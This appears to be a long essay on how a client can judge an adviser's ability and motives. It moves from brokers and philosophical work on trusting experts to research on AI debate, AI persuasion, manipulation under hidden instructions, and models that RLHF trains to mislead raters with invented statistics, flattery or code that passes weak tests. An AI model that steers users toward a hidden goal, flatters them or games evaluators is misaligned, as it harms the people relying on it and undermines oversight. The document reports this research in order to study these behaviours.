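Hiding the user's finances removed most of the gap, but hiding other details did not. When GPT-5.5 could not look up the user's job, its insurance gap grew from 122 to 171 dollars a month, perhaps because it relied more on the financial details that remained. Letting an agent read fewer emails could also widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was 248 dollars when it could open only two emails, and 59 dollars when it could open all ten. The researchers suspect that agents limited to a few emails chose the financial ones. For most of the capable models, a price limit in dollars brought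 the gap close to zero.

Unlike the studies of estate agents, this one varied the client, not the adviser's gain. The results show that some agents let a user's wealth influence their advice even when it had no bearing on what the user wanted. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have taken "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option that such a person would be happy with. The results can't show that the agents were serving someone else, because no airline or insurer was paying the models. The users and their emails were invented, and each user made only one request, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in real use.

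### Trying the comparison on one adviser

The engineer could ask her broker whether he owns shares in her old firm and what he is doing with them. His answer would be hard to interpret, because he might honestly advise her to do something different from what he does himself. She has most of her savings in one company, which is a good reason to sell some of the shares whatever happens to the contract. If the shares make up 1 per cent of his savings, he could keep his and still be right to tell her to sell.

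It would be better to keep her circumstances the same and change what he stands to gain. Suppose he makes most of his money on whatever a client buys next. She could tell him that if she sells, she will put the money in a savings account that pays him nothing, and then ask whether he still thinks she should. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of honest brokers would repeat their advice, and 60 per cent of self-serving ones would too. Some of the self-serving brokers would do so hoping to change her mind about the savings account later. If he repeats his advice, the chance that he is self-serving falls from 10 per cent to about 7. If he now advises her to keep the shares, it rises to 47 per cent.

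A clever broker may realise that a client is testing him and repeat his advice for that reason. Advisers can also pass the ownership test cheaply. Suppose an adviser puts 10,000 dollars into a fund that underperforms by 2.5 per cent a year, so that he can tell clients he owns it. This costs him 250 dollars a year. If his clients have a million dollars in the fund and it pays him half a per cent, he earns 5,000 dollars. A client should therefore ask how much of his savings he has in the fund. Linnainmaa and colleagues' evidence is strong partly because the advisers had no reason to expect anyone to compare their portfolios with their clients'.

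Many advisers have no comparable stake; a surgeon, for example, seldom has the same disease as the patient. Researchers can sometimes compare doctors with different financial needs instead. Levitt and Syverson cite work by Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings, who found that doctors were much more likely to perform caesareans in areas where falling birth rates left them fewer deliveries to earn from. But these areas may also differ in ways that affect how many women need the operation.

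A single client also sees too few sales to make this comparison. Levitt and Syverson's figures imply that, even after their adjustments, the price of an individual house typically differed from their prediction by about 12 per cent, which would hide a gap of 3.7 per cent in any one sale. Seeing such a gap clearly would take roughly 80 sales of agents' own houses and 80 of clients', and most people sell only a few houses in their lives.

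This is less of a problem with an AI agent. If the agent keeps no memory of earlier conversations, a user can make the same request 50 times with access to her inbox and 50 times without, and compare the results. She would have to ask for something that her emails shouldn't affect, such as the cheapest direct flight on a given day.

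## Using other experts, track records and opposed advisers

The engineer can't put the same question to her broker fifty times, but she can ask a second broker. Suppose the second broker looks at the same shares and tells her to keep them. At least one of the two brokers is wrong, and she doesn't know enough about the market to tell which.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, set out this problem for modern philosophers, though he traces it back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman's novice has to choose between two experts without becoming an expert herself. She has no opinions about the subject, or none that she trusts, so she can't grade the experts by how often they agree with her. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in experts is blind. Goldman is a little more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence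 that she could use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. what third parties think of each expert, including the credentials they have given him
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

If the client suspects manipulation, she also has to ask how easily an adviser could fake each of these.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

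Goldman doesn't expect the novice to follow the experts' arguments, but the novice can watch how they answer each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of speed and polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have those too. Grundmann, in the handbook chapter *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate deserves much weight, because a quack may do as well as a real expert or better. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. So a clever manipulator needs only some preparation to do well on this test. Doing well is harder when his answers have to include facts that the client can look up.

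Inventing a title is even easier, as the made-up financial credentials in the Australian survey showed. A real licence takes years to earn, and the client can check it with whoever issued it. But even a genuine credential is better evidence of ability than of aims, and a manipulator can recruit someone who already has one. Levy describes campaigns to cast doubt on climate science and other research, organised by people Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call "merchants of doubt". The organisers won over Frederick Seitz, a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences, and set up their own institutions and prizes.

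Interests do affect what experts conclude. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. (Companies may also choose to sponsor research on drugs that already look promising, so bias need not explain the whole gap.)

An adviser who wants to hide an interest well has to spend money on something respectable. Levy notes that the tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. Someone who looked up those studies could have found nothing false in them. Accusing the other side of having an interest too costs much less. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists depend on grants and prestige, which is true of most scientists. Levy doesn't think the pressures on the two sides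 are equal, but he doubts a novice could work this out for herself.

### When agreement counts

A third broker who says "sell" may strengthen the case for selling, depending on how he came to say it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking them.

He proves this with likelihood ratios. Call the first expert X and the second Y, and suppose that both accept some claim. Then

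*ratio for both opinions = ratio for X's opinion × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)*

If Y is just as likely to follow X into a false belief as into a true one, the part in brackets is 1 and Y's opinion adds nothing. Y doesn't have to copy X every time for this to happen. If he follows X only 40 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, his agreement is still worthless.

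Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer gives the sale a 20 per cent chance of being good for her, and that her broker is twice as likely to recommend a good sale as a bad one. His advice raises her estimate to 33 per cent. What a second broker's agreement adds depends on how independent he is:

| Second broker | Agrees if the sale is good | Agrees if the sale is bad | Her estimate after both |
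|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeats what the first one says** | 90% | 90% | 33% |
| **Partly relies on the first one** | 90% | 60% | 43% |
| **Works on his own** | 80% | 40% | 50% |

A manipulator can easily produce agreement by sending the person he advises to colleagues who owe him a favour. It is risky for him to seek agreement from people who would contradict him if he were wrong.

Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to be independent enough. The second expert may have gathered his own evidence, like a second eyewitness. Or he may have started from the first expert's reasons, looked for objections that the first had missed, and found that they failed. A second broker who begins by reading the first broker's case can therefore still add evidence, provided he would have rejected a bad case.

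Experts can also depend on each other without knowing it. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume independence until they have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. The engineer's brokers may have read the same analyst's report even if they have never met. For similar reasons, a small group can outweigh a large one. Goldman would not side with creationists against evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions.

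Levy replies that novices can't judge independence either. Scientists constantly have to rely on each other. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust and ignores whole lines of research because her colleagues have given up on them. Only someone who knows a field well can tell whether its scientists defer to each other too much. People who reject a consensus take advantage of this by calling the consensus groupthink.

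Grundmann trusts consensus more, and considers it the best general sign that an expert judgement is right. But he sees that the client can't start there, because she has to know who the experts are before she can count their opinions. He suggests that she begin by trusting science to choose its own members through training, competition and mutual criticism, and stop if she learns that this process has failed. This rule is sensible for questions about vaccines or the climate, but there is no scientific consensus on whether the engineer's old firm will keep its largest contract. She can, however, judge the independence of two brokers much more easily than that of a whole science. She can ask each broker which reports he read, and avoid telling the second what the first said.

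### Track records that a client can read

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. To use them, she has to know which of the expert's past answers were right, and she can sometimes check later what she couldn't have worked out at the time. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. If someone keeps getting such things right in advance, a novice can conclude that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns what it is. She can extend this conclusion to the people he has trained or recommends.

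A correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess when a question has very many possible answers. Nobody lands a spacecraft on the moon by luck. But whether a share will rise or fall has only two answers, so a record of correct forecasts is easy to fake. A swindler could write to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this month and the other half that it will fall. The next month he would write only to those who got the right forecast, and split them again. After five months, 32 people would have seen him be right five times in a row, and he would have sent fewer than 2,000 letters. None of the 32 could detect the trick from their own letters, because they would need his complete list of forecasts from a source he doesn't control.

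Levy's main objection to all five of Goldman's criteria is that only an expert can apply them well enough to settle a real dispute, though he accepts that they are the right criteria and that people already use them. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside his own field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that if a distinguished physicist shouldn't adjudicate between epidemiologists, there is no reason to expect a novice to do better.

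Track records are a good test of this because checking them seems to require the least expertise. Sometimes it does require very little, as with the eclipse. Levy's own example of a car mechanic is harder. If the new brakes work, the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads, but he may have replaced pads that would have lasted another year, which is how a dishonest mechanic would cheat. Asking friends how often their pads are replaced doesn't settle it, because they drive differently and on different roads. Disputes in which the experts can't agree on the record are harder still. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, while others find that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession. With that unresolved, a novice has little hope of checking who was right about the harm done by Covid lockdowns.

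A broker's record is harder to judge than an eclipse prediction but easier than advice to replace brake pads. The driver never finds out how long her old pads would have lasted, but share prices are public, so the engineer can see what would have happened if a client had ignored the broker's advice. However, a broker can also be right by luck. If a skilled broker gets 60 per cent of his calls right and an unskilled one gets 50 per cent, the skilled broker is only 1.5 times as likely to get exactly 12 out of 20 right. For 60 out of 100, the ratio is about 7.5. The engineer needs no expertise to read the record, but she needs a long one, and she can learn more from it about the broker's skill than about his aims.

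Levy also argues that disputes don't last when the track record is easy to read, so anyone still in doubt is probably facing one where the record is hard to read. That seems right for public controversies, but it applies less to a client choosing an adviser for the first time, who may not have checked the record yet.

Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. The engineer trusts the financial regulator, so she trusts the brokers on its register. This works if the regulator deserves her trust. If she had instead trusted a crooked investment newsletter, checking whether a broker had its approval would only mislead her further. Levy would rather improve the signs people rely on than teach people to read them. When cities grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, governments, trade associations and stock exchanges found other ways to vouch for sellers,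 and he thinks expert advice now needs something similar.

### What an adviser's silence can reveal

The second broker can also be useful because he wants something different from the first. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition between self-interested advisers brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the client can verify what the advisers tell her, so they can hide things from her but not lie.

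They found that a client may not need competition if she knows enough about the subject and about what the adviser wants. For example, suppose the broker has a report that grades the sale from 1 (bad for the engineer) to 5 (good for her), and that she considers every grade equally likely at first. He wants her to think the grade is high. He can show her the report or say nothing about it.

If she took his silence to mean an average grade of 3, he would show her a 4 or a 5 and hide anything lower. But she can work that out, so silence must mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. A broker with a 3 would now rather show it than let her assume a 2. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a broker with a 2 would show it as well. The only grade left to hide is a 1, so she can take his silence to mean the lowest grade.

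This takes a lot of sophistication, because she has to know that the report exists, know which way the broker leans, and follow the reasoning to the end. A less sophisticated client treats silence as uninformative and stays at 3. Her broker can then hide every 1 and 2 without penalty. A second broker who also wants her to sell would hide the same grades, so competition alone doesn't protect her.

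Now suppose the second adviser has the same report and wants her to keep the shares. He will show her the 1s and 2s that the first one hides. Between them they reveal every grade except perhaps a 3, and she assumes a 3 anyway. She gets the right answer without knowing what either of them wanted. This illustrates Milgrom and Roberts's argument that if advisers' interests conflict sharply enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the client's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

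The argument is weaker if the client can't be sure that a report exists. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the broker has none. His silence may then be innocent, and even a sophisticated client can lower her estimate only to about 2.6, so a broker with a 1 or a 2 does better by pretending to have no report. This is another reason for the engineer to ask him directly what research he has read. He can stay silent safely, but a false answer would be a lie that someone might later expose.

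### When one adviser is better than two

Milgrom and Roberts assume that advisers already have their information, but real advisers have to find it, and a rival may make them less willing to. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models advisers who each decide how much to spend on research and later reveal only what helps their case. An adviser gains from research when it turns up something in his favour. If he skips it, he has nothing to show, and the client thinks worse of his case than she should. A second adviser's evidence will on average correct part of her mistake, so the first adviser loses less by skipping research. The same is true of the second. This happens whether they want the same thing or opposite things, and the client can end up worse off than with one adviser who worked harder.

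Here is how that could happen, again with invented figures. The sale is equally likely to be good or bad for the engineer. A single broker who wants her to sell works hard and discovers the truth 90 per cent of the time. Two opposed brokers each discover it only 60 per cent of the time. Each broker shows what he finds only if it suits him. If the engineer has no idea whether the sale is good, she tosses a coin.

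| How often she decides correctly | One hard-working broker | Two opposed, lazier brokers |
|---|---|---|
| **She reads silence as bad news** | 95% | 80% |
| **She ignores silence** | 73% | 80% |

The sophisticated client does better with a single broker, because when the broker says nothing, she can be fairly sure the sale is bad. When two opposed brokers both say nothing, their silences cancel out. The unsophisticated client does better with two, even though each of them works less. So the 2017 result is a warning mainly for clients who are good at reading their advisers, and few people with a much cleverer adviser can count on being that good. The model also assumes that advisers benefit in direct proportion to how far they shift the client's belief, which doesn't fit a broker who gets his fee only if the client sells.

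In a later paper, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), Kartik, Lee and Suen find that when disclosure is costly, each additional adviser makes the others disclose less, and this too can harm the client, even if the advisers' interests conflict. When concealment is costly, each additional adviser makes the others disclose more. If so, second opinions should be worth more where the law punishes advisers for leaving things out.

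### Debates in front of a judge

AI safety researchers have tested opposed advisers more directly than economists have, because they want humans to be able to supervise systems that know more than humans do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They hoped lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare this kind of debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that may be wrong.

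Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long text, but in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that in this kind of set-up, debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the judges see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone. Debate thus seems to help more by revealing hidden evidence, as in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, than by helping the judge weigh evidence she already has.

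Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges who already had opinions about Covid-19. Half accepted the mainstream science and half were sceptical of it. Each judge decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The judges then questioned either two opposed AI advisers or a single one over three rounds and decided again. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the lone adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer.

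The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates, but slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Debate's advantage was largest for mainstream judges, who finished at 71.1 per cent after debates and about 56 per cent after consultancies. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and the 4.7-point gap between them could be due to chance. Each judge took part in several sessions, so the results come from fewer people than sessions.

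The consultancy results are the most useful part for a client with one adviser:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | the right answer | 135 | 90% |
| **Wrong** | the right answer | 83 | 75% |
| **Right** | the wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| **Wrong** | the wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

When the adviser was wrong, he persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right answer to abandon it. Across all sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the adviser 84 per cent of the time when he was right and 63 per cent when he was wrong. That gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, so a judge who was convinced had learned very little about whether he was right. The judges could question him, which the engineer might have expected to help more.

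A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used less familiar topics, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) and the history of supersonic airliners. Each of the 507 participants took part in one of five set-ups. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns for each. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

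Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 51.3 to 48.8. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy, and with groups of that size the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Debate looks so much better partly because its group started 10 points lower. Its final accuracy is also not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The experiment supports the COVID-19 result but doesn't add much to it.

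Carro and colleagues also measured how accurately groups judged a debate, by sorting participants' separate answers into groups and taking a vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate before their final answer did not improve accuracy (63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it). If the engineer wants help from friends, she should let each of them read both brokers' arguments and write down an answer before they talk.

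### Whether the lone adviser gets a fair test

In these experiments, the lone adviser has to defend whichever answer the researchers assign, and half the time that answer is false. Real advisers usually argue for what they believe, so Fabien Roger and others have objected that the experiments make consultancy look worse than it is.

In the COVID-19 study, judges were right 84 per cent of the time when their adviser was right and 37 per cent when he was wrong. If they behaved the same way with an adviser who was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be right in about 79 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent after debates. They would do better still by always taking his advice. The two methods break even when the adviser is right about 70 per cent of the time. Debate therefore does little for a client whose adviser is usually right and honest, but it helps a lot when the adviser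 is arguing for something false, because judges who heard only a wrong adviser were right just 37 per cent of the time.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a fairer comparison, though only with AI judges. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. With a critic, the scores rose by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and did not change noticeably in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

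The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, the judge did less of its own checking once the critic had given its view, and treated the disagreement as just another opinion. The researchers themselves say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

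They also found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, not from later rounds of argument. This helps the engineer, who is unlikely to get two brokers into the same room. She could show the second broker the first one's case, ask him what is wrong with it, and check his answer. If he says the firm renewed the same contract early the last two times, she can look that up in old annual reports, even if she knows little about him.

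### AI systems as judges

A client might also hand the job of judging to an AI system. Carro and colleagues tried this with models weaker than the one doing the arguing, and the results varied more than the title of their paper suggests:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% |
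| **GPT-4o** | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and the collapse of Gemma, a very small model, are clearly too large to be chance. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so debate could do little to help them. When the researchers instructed the models to hold particular beliefs, half of them false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely moved. Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges at least as accurate as people on the COVID-19 claims, at 70 per cent by default and 79 per cent when the models imitated particular kinds of people. A client can't assume that an AI judge will protect her from a cleverer AI adviser, but some AI judges do better than others.

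Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, whose opinions are probably not fully independent, outvoted judges gave in during discussion more often when they were right than when they were wrong. With three judges, 26 per cent of those who were right switched, compared with 18 per cent of those who were wrong. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of this kind from 58 to 64 per cent.

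## Judging advice from a more capable AI system

Suppose the engineer asks an AI system whether she should sell. It probably knows more about shares than she does, and perhaps more than her broker. She needs to judge both its ability and its aims, as she did with him.

An AI system's aims come from different sources than the broker's. The system earns no fee, but the company that offers it may, and can give it standing instructions that users never see. Training can also leave it with habits that nobody intended, such as agreeing with whoever is asking. So a user who asks what the adviser gains, a question that helped a little with the broker, will learn more about the company than about the system.

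### How well AI systems persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system, and they compared each partner's effect with that of a non-political chat.

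The human persuaders had every reason to try hard. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people further than any of the human groups did:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
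|---|---|---|
| **132 ordinary members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **19 professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **87 top performers from a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **56 elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether these averages hid a few people who were as persuasive as the AI systems. Among the 275 people in the first two experiments, they found nobody whose results beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent for the human groups.

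In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a chat about something else, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

### Speed and volume

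The human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems' averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tried improving the debaters and then slowing the AI systems.

The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers then limited some AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length. These systems and the coached debaters tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

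Slowing the AI systems also cut the number of checkable factual claims they made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants who talked to a slowed system rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less from it, while their sense that it understood them fell by only 7 points. These results suggest that the AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information in the time available.

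The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed AI systems, but were just as persuasive. People may make each claim more persuasive, or do something else that the count doesn't include.

A client may not have time to check so many claims. If each one took her five minutes (an invented figure), a 14-minute chat containing 37 claims would leave her with about three hours of checking. She could ask the AI for its three strongest reasons, with a source for each, and look those up before reading any further. This might protect her, though nobody in these experiments tried it, and it would at least leave her with a number of claims she can check.

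### What persuasion shows about harm

Persuading someone doesn't necessarily harm them. The policy questions had no agreed right answers, and a participant who changed her mind after reading many relevant facts may simply have become better informed.

But Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people felt they had learned as much from the false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Manner is therefore no better a guide to whether an AI system is trustworthy than to whether a broker is. It may be worse, since participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic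 and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

The effects mostly wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations remained after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about politics, where people have time to change their minds back. It is less reassuring about advice, because people may act on it before its influence fades, as the engineer would if an AI system talked her into selling her shares by Friday.

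The experiments also tested only text conversations between strangers, with small sums at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be more or less persuasive aloud or face to face, and that an AI that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the client already knows and trusts. The client's broker could therefore still be harder to resist than a chatbot.

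The researchers told each AI system which side to argue, so none of this is evidence about the systems' aims. But it does suggest that the engineer should conclude little from being convinced. A system that can build a strong case for either side is like the skilled advocate described earlier, whose faultless argument should have moved her estimate by only about one percentage point.

### Testing an AI system for manipulation

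Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. They work at Google and tested its model Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This is close to the account on which manipulators bypass reason, so it has the same gap, in that James would not count as a manipulator even though he drove Jacques to suicide, because he used sound arguments.

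The nine studies included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Some then discussed the question with Gemini, which had secret instructions to favour one option. Others read cards that also favoured one option. Afterwards everyone answered the question again and decided whether to act on their answer, for instance by staking a small bonus on their chosen investments.

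Both versions of Gemini's secret instructions gave it the same kind of hidden goal. One version told it to use particular manipulative tactics, while the other told it not to deceive people or make things up. Another AI system searched Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini did not.

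Using the tactics more often did not reliably make Gemini more successful. In the policy studies, both versions beat the cards at changing opinions and at getting people to sign a petition, and neither version did better than the other. In finance, where Gemini had its largest effects, both versions made people more likely to change their choice of fund and to stake their bonus. Instructions to manipulate helped only with strengthening a preference that people already had. The health studies were the exception. There the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did, while the version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. (The health cards claimed to be reviews from a focus group, and people found them unusually convincing.)

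Individual tactics had mixed results too. People were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had maligned a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust for the number they tested. Gemini may also have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting.

The results suggest that a client can't rely on an adviser's style to catch manipulation. When Gemini had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, about 63 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain none of the eight tactics, if its replies were independent of each other. A polite, calm conversation is therefore weak evidence that the adviser has no hidden goal. The client also can't work out from this study how suspicious to be if she spots a tactic, because every participant talked to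 a version of Gemini with a hidden goal. The eight tactics don't include selective evidence, although every participant heard a one-sided case.

She should also be careful about applying these results to herself. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, and participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The funds and the supplements were fictitious, so nobody suffered a real loss. The study shows that a hidden instruction can make a capable model steer people's choices with money at stake, without using many of the tactics people would recognise as manipulative.

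### Misleading people without anyone intending it

An AI adviser might also mislead its clients when no one has told it to. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score well on those predictions. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, the training rewards both.

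In 2024 this worry seemed to have strong experimental support. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether an answer to a question was right, and ten minutes for a program. Training made people approve the answers more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. Where the model was wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent for questions, and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programs. The paper became known for these increases of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points.

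The trained models' mistakes were harder to notice. In the reading task, the models invented statistics or picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. In the programming task, they wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people thought to run but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

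Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and made it too easy for models to score well without doing the task. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

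One successful correction doesn't show how the other experiments would turn out, but it is no longer safe to quote the 24 and 18 point increases as the effect of ordinary training. Part of the programming result was also less surprising than it looked. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, and it could earn that reward with programs that failed the harder tests.

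The critics do not dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and other research supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model that RLHF made more popular but also more misleading. After training, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating. On a set of test questions called Marketplace, it also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and vague wording, and more often misled people with true statements, which is called paltering.

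Flattery is the best-known result of training on approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing answers tended to prefer those that matched their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

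A flattering adviser is an odd case for theories of manipulation because it may have no hidden plan and nothing to gain, and the client may enjoy every conversation. But if the engineer mentions that she is tired of worrying about her shares, it may tell her to sell because she seems to want to. It would have given her the same advice even if selling were bad for her, which is what she feared about the broker.

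### AI agents as clients

The engineer might give the broker's case to an AI agent and let it decide how far to believe him. To be useful, the agent would have to allow for the broker's fee. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Oktar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 test of this by Wu and colleagues. In simple experiments, AI models discounted advice from sources with something to gain much as an ideal reasoner would (a correlation above 0.8). They did much worse on real advertising from YouTube videos, which is closer to what a broker's client faces.

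Robinson and colleagues tested a harsher case, in which some of the advice was deliberate sabotage. Five AI models played Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets, in which one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Another model, which had the solution, advised the player under instructions either to help it or to make it fail. The adviser gained nothing either way, so the experiment tests resistance to sabotage rather than to a conflict of interest.

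The researchers scored each player's vigilance from 1, for always using good advice and resisting bad, to −1 for the reverse:

| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance, no warning | Vigilance, warned of possible sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| **Grok 4 Fast** | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
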